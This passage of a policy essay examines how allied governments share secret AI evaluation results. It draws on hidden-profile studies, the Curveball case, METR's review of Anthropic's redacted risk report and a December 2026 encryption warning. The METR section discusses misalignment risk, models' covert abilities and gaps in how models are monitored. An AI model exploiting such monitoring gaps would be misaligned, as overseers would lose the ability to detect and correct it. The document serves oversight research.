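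The reporting rate has to account for the possibility that the partner never tested the model. If there is a 50% chance that the partner did, and a 60% chance that it would then share an alarming result, the effective rate is again 30%. Most of the Network's members never received Claude Mythos Preview, so a government would have been wrong to take comfort from their silence.

A partner's silence can be evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose the partner has tested the model, and it shares 90% of its reassuring results but only 30% of its alarming ones, because it classifies the rest. The chance of hearing nothing is then 58% if the model is dangerous and 22% if it is harmless, so silence should raise the estimated probability of danger from 10% to 23%. The American centre's halt on publication seems to cover American models whatever the results, so outsiders can infer much less from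 it. An ally that knows which models the centre has tested, and usually hears about the harmless ones, could infer more.

### What groups do with information that one member holds

These calculations describe what partners should conclude once they have the evidence. Psychologists have found that groups often fail to pool their evidence, even when none of it is secret.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked American university students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good, four neutral and four bad facts, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. A was therefore the best choice for anyone who knew all the facts.

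The students read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four. In 18 groups, every member had read all the facts. In another 21, each member had read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's eight good ones, and those two were different for each person. Each member had also read all of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Together, the four still had all the facts. The researchers warned the students that other members might have information they lacked.

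Among groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 24% of groups with divided information. In a third version of the experiment, the researchers divided the information so that half of each group would lean towards B and half towards C, expecting the disagreement to make the discussion more thorough. Only 12% of these groups chose A, although the difference from 24% could easily be due to chance.

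Discussion made the bias worse. Among students with divided information who were meant to lean towards B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Students also came away remembering more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. Stasser and Titus suggested that a fact known to all four members was more likely to come up than a fact known to one, because any of the four could mention it, and that people tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer. The seven groups with divided information that chose A all had at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

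Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best choice is visible only to someone with all the evidence. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of it, covering more than 3,000 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew. Groups did better when they covered more of the unshared facts, and this mattered more than the proportion of the conversation they spent on them. Meeting in person was no better than communicating by computer.

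Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar result in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. For allied governments, this suggests that discussing published test scores at length would do little to improve a joint assessment.

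Joint assessment probably works better when the members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when important clues were divided. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. British and American testers, who have worked together since 2024, may have this advantage, but a crisis group assembled from ten countries' institutes probably would not.

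Even complete disclosure may not be enough, because people judge new evidence partly by whether it fits the opinion they already hold. Later experimenters estimated that, for this reason alone, almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if they exchanged all the relevant information.

In some ways, several governments should do better than the four students. The students had to rely on memory, because the researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion. Officials have documents, specialists and usually more than one meeting, and they can ask a partner for whatever seems to be missing. The researchers also deliberately divided the facts to mislead each student, which would rarely happen by chance.

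Secrecy could produce a similar division of information, though. Governments are more likely to classify an alarming finding than a reassuring one, so the facts all partners know will tend to make a model look safer than the full evidence would. In the experiment, similarly, the bad points about A were common knowledge and the good ones were scattered. Officials also have national positions to defend, and the law may forbid them to mention the decisive fact. The experiments can't show how often governments would fail, but they are good evidence that permission to share is not enough. Someone has to ask each partner what it knows that the others don't.

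### Curveball

The best-documented case of allies misjudging a weapons threat when the evidence was divided between them concerns Iraq. An Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany and told its foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The American inquiries refer only to a foreign service, but Germany's role has been public for years.

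*Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, is the main account. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Germans supplied the material for almost 100 reports, which an American military intelligence service distributed to other agencies. The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he disliked Americans and would refuse to talk to them. The military service saw itself as a conduit and did not try to establish whether he was reliable. Each agency could reasonably have assumed that another had checked him.

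One American did meet Curveball before the war, in May 2000, for a medical test. The official thought Curveball had a hangover and worried that he might be an alcoholic. He was also surprised that Curveball spoke English, since the Germans had said he could not.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. The commission found that almost all of their information on the mobile facilities came from Curveball. The agencies had identified one of the few supporting sources as a fabricator in May 2002 but had failed to withdraw his report. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Curveball's account came from an eyewitness, and cited other sources in support.

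In April 2002, another allied service warned the CIA that parts of Curveball's behaviour were typical of fabricators, although it still believed much of what he said. That autumn, according to a senior CIA officer, a German official told the CIA over lunch that Curveball might have had a breakdown and might be inventing his story. The German added that his service would deny this if anyone asked. CIA officers argued about these warnings, but Powell never heard about them. The agency's two most senior leaders told the commission that they hadn't known of them either.

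The CIA was unable to question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the contradictions in his account. Investigators also found that he had been out of Iraq at the supposed time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. In May 2004, the American agencies withdrew his reports as fabrications.

Britain had been using reports from the same source. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) concluded that an allied service's reports on biological agent production were seriously flawed, which removed the grounds for British judgements based on them. In 2002, two governments had appeared to reach similar conclusions about the mobile facilities separately, but both had relied heavily on the same man, so their agreement was not independent corroboration.

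Direct access would probably have exposed Curveball sooner, since it did so within a couple of months in 2004. It is less clear that this would have changed the decision to go to war, because better evidence helps only if the people in charge are prepared to change their minds. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes an email from shortly before Powell's speech, in which a CIA official told a colleague who doubted Curveball that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

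An AI model is easier to check than a human source because several institutes can give it the same test. But an ally that receives a score without the model or the logs is in much the same position as the Americans who received Curveball's reports.

### Evidence that only an outside reviewer saw

The effect of withheld evidence is usually hard to observe, because people who have seen it can't say what they would have thought without it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a partial exception. The company published a redacted version and showed the internal one to METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR's October review shows how two readers of the same assessment can reach different views of a risk, but it covered only the section on misalignment (the possibility that models act against their developer's intentions), not the assessment of chemical and biological weapons.

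*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that it monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

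The difference affects the reasons for the verdict more than the verdict itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with several claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that most kinds of harm are likely to be mitigated. If monitoring is weak, the second claim is weaker and the conclusion depends more on the first. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

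An ally told only that the risk was "low" might assume that the same safeguards would keep the next model's risk low, while an ally that knew METR's reasons would expect the conclusion to stop holding as soon as models became more capable. Two partners can therefore agree about the current model and still be badly prepared for a disagreement about the next one.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR said that the company's feedback had not changed its conclusions. In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

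The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public version as reporting a considerable speed-up of less than a factor of two. In the version METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement summarized the central estimate fairly, but gave readers little indication of how close it was to 2. Drawing on the private evidence, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's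 early warning threshold.

Small omissions like this matter most near a threshold. If two governments have agreed to act at a certain level, and one hears "below the threshold" while the other hears "just below, and possibly above", only the second will start preparing.

METR reduced the harm from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know roughly what is missing and that METR's conclusions depended on it. An ally with the same information would at least have no reason to assume that the withheld evidence was reassuring.

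### Whether separate judgements are safer

One argument against joint assessment is that allies are better off forming their judgements separately. If every government reasons from the same evidence, a single bad test or persuasive liar can mislead them all, while a government that has reached its own judgement may notice the mistake. This danger is real and can be much larger than it looks.

The three alarming results described earlier together implied an 88% chance of danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three tests share a flaw, such as a fault in the grading software, that makes them raise the alarm about any model. The chance of three alarms is then about 0.56 if the model is dangerous and 0.11 if it is harmless. The estimated chance of danger falls to 37%, so the partners should no longer act, and most of the benefit of having three tests is lost.

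But three institutes that use the same software will make the same mistake even if they keep their judgements apart, and each will be less likely to discover it than if they had talked. The testers in the Network's pilot exercise needed both separate runs and shared transcripts to find the faults in their software. In the Iraqi case, the British and American judgements were formally separate but had a common source, which nobody outside could see.

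The experiments also give limited support to the idea that disagreement corrects errors by itself. Stasser and Titus expected groups with conflicting views to find the best candidate more often, but those groups did not. A formal critic may help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using devil's advocacy, where someone deliberately argues against the favoured choice, made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. A critic can challenge weak reasoning but can't raise a test result that another country has withheld.

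The strongest argument for separation is that the first opinion can influence the rest, so each institute should test the model and write down its estimate before it sees anyone else's. The partners can then exchange evidence, look for shared sources and faults, and write a joint assessment that records any remaining disagreement. This adds little time if they test during the same weeks. But each institute must have the model, which the White House's request in September 2026 would have delayed for Britain, and must show the others enough of its evidence for them to find its mistakes.

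## Releasing a warning without the evidence behind it

Secrecy rules will sometimes stop an institute from showing its partners any evidence, even when it badly wants them to act, but it can still warn them. A warning can contain up to three things: the danger, advice on what to do, and evidence that the danger is real. Two hypothetical findings show how these differ.

In an American trial, 9 of 40 novices using an unreleased model complete a critical step in making a dangerous virus, compared with 2 of 40 without it. The testers learned which step was critical from a secret report on a real group. British testers find that a model already on sale can take over a common hospital ventilation controller in 8 of 10 attempts, using a flaw nobody knew about. The manufacturer needs six weeks to fix it.

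| | American biological finding | British cyber finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | A forthcoming model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon | A current model can take over a hospital controller |
| **Advice** | Screen DNA orders more strictly and ask the developer to delay the release | Disconnect the controllers from the internet until the fix arrives |
| **Evidence** | The trial data, the critical step and the secret report | The flaw, the attack code and the logs |

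The evidence is the hardest part to release, because it contains nearly everything that would help an attacker or expose a source. Whether a partner needs it depends mostly on how much the advice costs to follow. A government should act if the cost of acting is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the danger. If disconnecting the controllers costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of harm, it's worth doing whenever the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right. Even a partner that thinks poorly of British testers would probably disconnect them without seeing the evidence.

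Delaying a model has greater downsides. Suppose a delay does 40% as much harm as it would prevent if the American warning is right, and that one partner thinks the warning has a 60% chance of being right while another thinks 30%. Only the first should delay the model. Repeating the warning more urgently gives the second partner little reason to change its mind, but sharing the trial data might persuade it. Evidence therefore matters most when partners disagree about a decision with serious downsides, which is also when they most need a joint assessment.

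A partner without the evidence also can't adapt the advice. A Japanese hospital with an older version of the controller would not know whether to disconnect it.

### Tearlines

A tearline is a shortened version of a secret report for people who aren't allowed to see the rest. The name comes from a line across the page, where a reader could tear off the releasable part below. American intelligence agencies have had a directive on tearlines since 2012 and use them to share the substance of a report without its sources and methods.

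The biological tearline might read, "A forthcoming American model substantially helps untrained people with a critical step in making a biological weapon." This protects the secret report and the identity of the step, but it leaves out how uncertain the result is. If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as 9 against 2 would still appear by chance in about one trial in 20. A British statistician would want to know that before advising ministers, and the Americans could add it without revealing anything about viruses.

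The cyber tearline is useless unless it names the controller, and naming it shows attackers where to look. Britain could send the name only to hospitals and allied cyber agencies, but so many people work in hospitals that the name could still leak.

Tearlines can also lead a partner to count the same test twice, because two agencies may each write one from it. Software security partly solves this problem by giving each flaw a standard reference number, called a CVE number, which organisations can reserve before anyone publishes the details. If institutes gave each dangerous-capability finding a neutral number, a partner that received two warnings could tell whether they came from the same finding.

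### A common severity scale

Partners could agree on a scale from 1 to 5 for how much harm a finding implies, and state separately how confident the testers are. Neither rating would help an attacker much. The American trial might rate 5 with low confidence and the British test 3 with high confidence. The ratings need to be separate because partners should respond to a severe but doubtful finding by running another test at once, and to a moderate but certain one by fixing something.

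Agreeing on words is difficult. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55–80%, while British analysts use it for 55–75%. The British scale also has a "realistic possibility", at 40–50%, which has no exact American equivalent.

A well-defined scale doesn't prevent disagreement about the facts. Nuclear regulators rate accidents from 1 to 7 on an international scale. In March 2011, four days after the Fukushima accident began, the French regulator publicly rated it 6 while the official Japanese rating was still 4. Japan raised its rating to 5 three days later and to 7 in April. The scale made the disagreement obvious, but resolving it required data from the reactors.

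Institutes could find out how differently they use a scale by each rating the same old, published results before a crisis. If the British institute usually rates a result one level higher than the American one does, both can allow for the difference.

### Conditions agreed before a crisis

Officials are cautious about what they release once they have a frightening result in front of them, so they could agree in advance what to release and when. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while still holding back the technical details.

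An agreement between institutes could work similarly. For the hospital controller, Britain might send partners the advice within two days and the technical details once most hospitals had installed the fix. No fix exists for the biological finding, so the conditions for release would have to depend on other events. The Americans might send the score within a week, release more of the trial data once an open-weight model performed equally well, and never release a successful protocol.

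Such agreements are weakest in the emergencies they are meant for. A government can always claim that a finding is exceptional, and partners can't judge the claim without the evidence. Making release automatic unless a named official objects in writing would help, because partners would then at least know that someone had decided to withhold something.

The official who decides whether to release a warning may also have conflicting interests. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a flaw can be both a danger and an asset to it. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process is biased, and noted that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knows about a flaw that someone else reports.

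### A duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have had a duty to warn since 2015, under Intelligence Community Directive 191. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. Agencies may waive it for several reasons, including when a warning would unduly endanger their own sources or those of a foreign partner.

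This duty would cover few AI test results. The biological finding has no known attacker, no intended victim and no date. The cyber finding would qualify only if an agency also learned that somebody planned to hurt patients at particular hospitals by attacking the controllers.

The duty to warn has led the United States to alert even its adversaries. In March 2024, American officials told Russia that terrorists might attack a large gathering in Moscow, and the American embassy publicly told US citizens to avoid concerts. Vladimir Putin dismissed the public warnings as provocation. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. Russian officials might have ignored better evidence too, but the case shows how little a bare warning can achieve when the recipient distrusts the sender.

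Allied governments could adopt a broader duty for AI that requires an institute whose finding passes an agreed severity level to tell its partners within, say, three days or record why it did not. Such a duty, which Trump's June order lacks, would get warnings to allies sooner but wouldn't make them more believable.

### Readers who see everything and vouch for it

A partner that cannot see the evidence can rely on the judgement of someone who can. Britain might nominate a biologist with security clearance to read the full American file in Washington and report only on whether the conclusion follows. The biologist could explain that the trial was small but well run, or that the participants described as novices had more training than that word suggests.

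The arrangement works best if the partners agree beforehand on the questions the reader will answer, such as whether the safeguards were on, whether the conclusion depends on one source, and how likely the reader thinks it is to be right. If the reader only endorsed the conclusion, the partner would be almost as badly informed as it is with a tearline.

Readers can examine only what the owner puts in the file, so they may not notice a missing test. They also depend on the owner for access, and may hesitate to contradict it if they want to see the next file. An American engineer could reproduce the hospital controller attack in a British laboratory within days, which would support the warning much more strongly than reading about it. But the biological trial would take months to repeat.

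Smaller members of the Network, such as Kenya, would probably have to rely on a reader from another country.

### Tests in the owner's facility

A partner that can't take the evidence away can sometimes have new tests run at the owner's secure facility. It brings its own questions, watches the owner run them on the model, and leaves with an agreed summary of the results. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of checking its size.

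American officials could settle most of the doubt about the cyber finding in an afternoon, without seeing the flaw, by bringing one of their own hospital controllers and watching the model attack it ten times. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding in at least six of the ten attacks, compared with about 0.6% for a model that succeeds only 20% of the time.

British visitors could test the biological model too, but only on written questions. High scores would make the American result more plausible but would not confirm that novices can do the work in a laboratory. The British would also reveal which questions they consider important, and those questions might be based on secret British information.

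The visitors need to know that they are testing the right model. Britain had this problem with the Chinese company Huawei, which paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared British staff examined its telecoms software. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that staff could not generally confirm that the code they examined matched the software running in British networks. An AI developer could give visitors a version with stronger safeguards or a smaller computing budget than the model they came to test.

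### Technical proofs that a test took place

Cryptography can reduce how much a partner has to take on trust. In the simplest method, called a commitment, the owner runs its report through a function that produces a short fingerprint and gives the partner only the fingerprint. If the owner releases the report later, the partner can check that nobody has changed it. The owner has to add random text to the report first, because the partner could otherwise guess a short secret, such as a score out of 40, by trying all 41 possibilities. Commitments are well established and take little computing power, but they don't show whether the original report was true.

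Secure hardware can do more, because some processors encrypt a model and a set of questions while they are in use, then sign a statement of which software ran on which data. This hides the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. UK AISI and Anthropic have tried this with the non-profit OpenMined, using a small, old model as a stand-in. The main weakness is that someone with physical access to the machines may be able to extract the signing keys. In October 2025, researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000 could do this on machines with current Intel and AMD processors. The owner of a secure facility has that access, and is also the party whose honesty the partner wants to check.

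A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, a system that could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. The leading models are much larger, and UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated corporate network. If one proof covered 2,000 tokens, a full attempt would need 50,000 proofs, which would take one machine up to 17 months even with the smaller model. Faster methods and more machines would shorten this, but in 2024 the technique was far from practical for long cyber tests.

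None of these methods can show that the testers chose sensible questions or tried hard enough. They also can't prove what 40 novices did in a laboratory, so they would do little to support the biological finding beyond keeping the records from being changed later.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a public warning but gave almost no evidence for it. They said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems.

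Their advice was much more specific. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It also listed older methods to find and remove, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Systems that could not change yet might temporarily use larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

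Britain confirmed the threat the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

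Whitehouse was in effect acting as a cleared reader. The value of the confirmation depends on what the British had seen, which is not public. A mathematical attack is unusually easy for an ally to check, because GCHQ's cryptographers would need only the argument, not a model or laboratory. If they worked through it, the confirmation is strong independent support, but if the Americans sent only a summary, the British were just repeating the American judgement. The word "valid" suggests that somebody checked the attack, but it is unclear who.

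The industry endorsements have a similar problem. Eight technology companies backed the American guidance, but two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had made the discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. These separate discoveries are better evidence that the danger is real, although the statement does not specify whether the companies found the same weaknesses. Separate discovery also makes the weaknesses look harder to keep secret, since a third group with a similar model might find them too.

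### How well the warning worked

Organisations mostly had good reasons to follow the advice even if they doubted the new warning, because governments already wanted them to change their encryption. An American order from June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems, and Britain wanted its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves.

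The warning was less useful for deciding how quickly to act. The NSA wanted the change sped up immediately, while the NCSC kept its timetable and insisted that the deadlines were not optional. The difference may reflect their audiences, since the NSA was mainly addressing operators of classified and military networks. But an organisation outside both countries could not tell whether the two agencies disagreed about the danger. A rushed change can cause failures in important systems, as Soghoian pointed out, so the right speed depends on the evidence the agencies withheld.

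People tried to infer the missing evidence from the advice. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. These curves are commonly used to secure websites. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one of them, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers can use that word for any attack that beats the intended security, even if it is impractical to run. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected.

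If Valsorda was right, the agencies' advice revealed the affected system, but their failure to name it still caused confusion. In that case, naming it would have done little further harm. If he was wrong, the secrecy worked, but engineers may have hurried to replace the wrong thing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described fears online that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Reuters reported a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves.

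The agencies might have been able to prove the danger without explaining the method. If an attack on a type of key is practical, a sceptic can create a new key and ask the agency to recover its secret half. A correct answer would be very convincing and would reveal only that the attack works. An ally could set this challenge privately. The agency could not meet it if the attack reduced the computing required but still left it impractically large, although it could demonstrate the attack on smaller keys. Some processors sign their proofs of testing with P-256, so a practical attack on P-256 would let an attacker forge those proofs.

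### The lattice results

Anthropic had published different cryptographic results on 30 November, two days before the official warning. It had found a quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several of the new post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers.

Outsiders could see both the work and an independent review of it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of outside cryptographers, reports that several members received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older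 attacks need far less computation and are already impractical.

For a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the attack takes roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n* operations, which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security, so this slower growth does not make them easier to break today. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon and considers it an open question whether they will threaten the standards.

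| | Unpublished weaknesses | Lattice results |
|---|---|---|
| **Affected systems** | Not named | Certain structured lattices, the type behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| **Method and cost of attack** | Secret | Published, with an outside cost estimate |
| **What the public could check** | Whether the official statements were consistent | The mathematics and the panel's reasoning |
| **What allies could check** | Unclear for Britain; unknown for most others | The same as the public |
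| **Advice** | Move faster to post-quantum encryption | Keep moving; use the highest practical security level and combine different systems |

Anthropic also reported that it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattice systems are secure, and asked AI companies to disclose what they try, which systems resist and how much effort they spend. An institute could give partners the same three facts about a model that fails a dangerous-capability test.

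Full publication of the lattice results did not prevent confusion. The NSA's warning came so soon afterwards that readers couldn't tell whether it referred to those results until Whitehouse said the two were "not in the same ballpark". A neutral reference number for each discovery would have prevented this.

The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic and the agencies should have published everything, because a practical attack on encryption in daily use could do enormous harm, whereas the lattice attack was easy to publish because it is useless to criminals. But much of what made the lattice publication trustworthy could also be done in secret. An allied panel could have received the unpublished work two weeks early, made its own estimate of the computation the attack requires, and stated publicly how many members had checked the argument and whether any disagreed.

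Such a panel may become harder to arrange. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering requiring security clearances and a first look at significant findings. It is unclear whether these would become formal rules. УНН's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a Politico report, describes European experts' fear of becoming dependent on American intelligence. If the NSA saw findings first, it could decide whether to warn an ally about a weakness in the ally's own encryption, and how much of the evidence to share.
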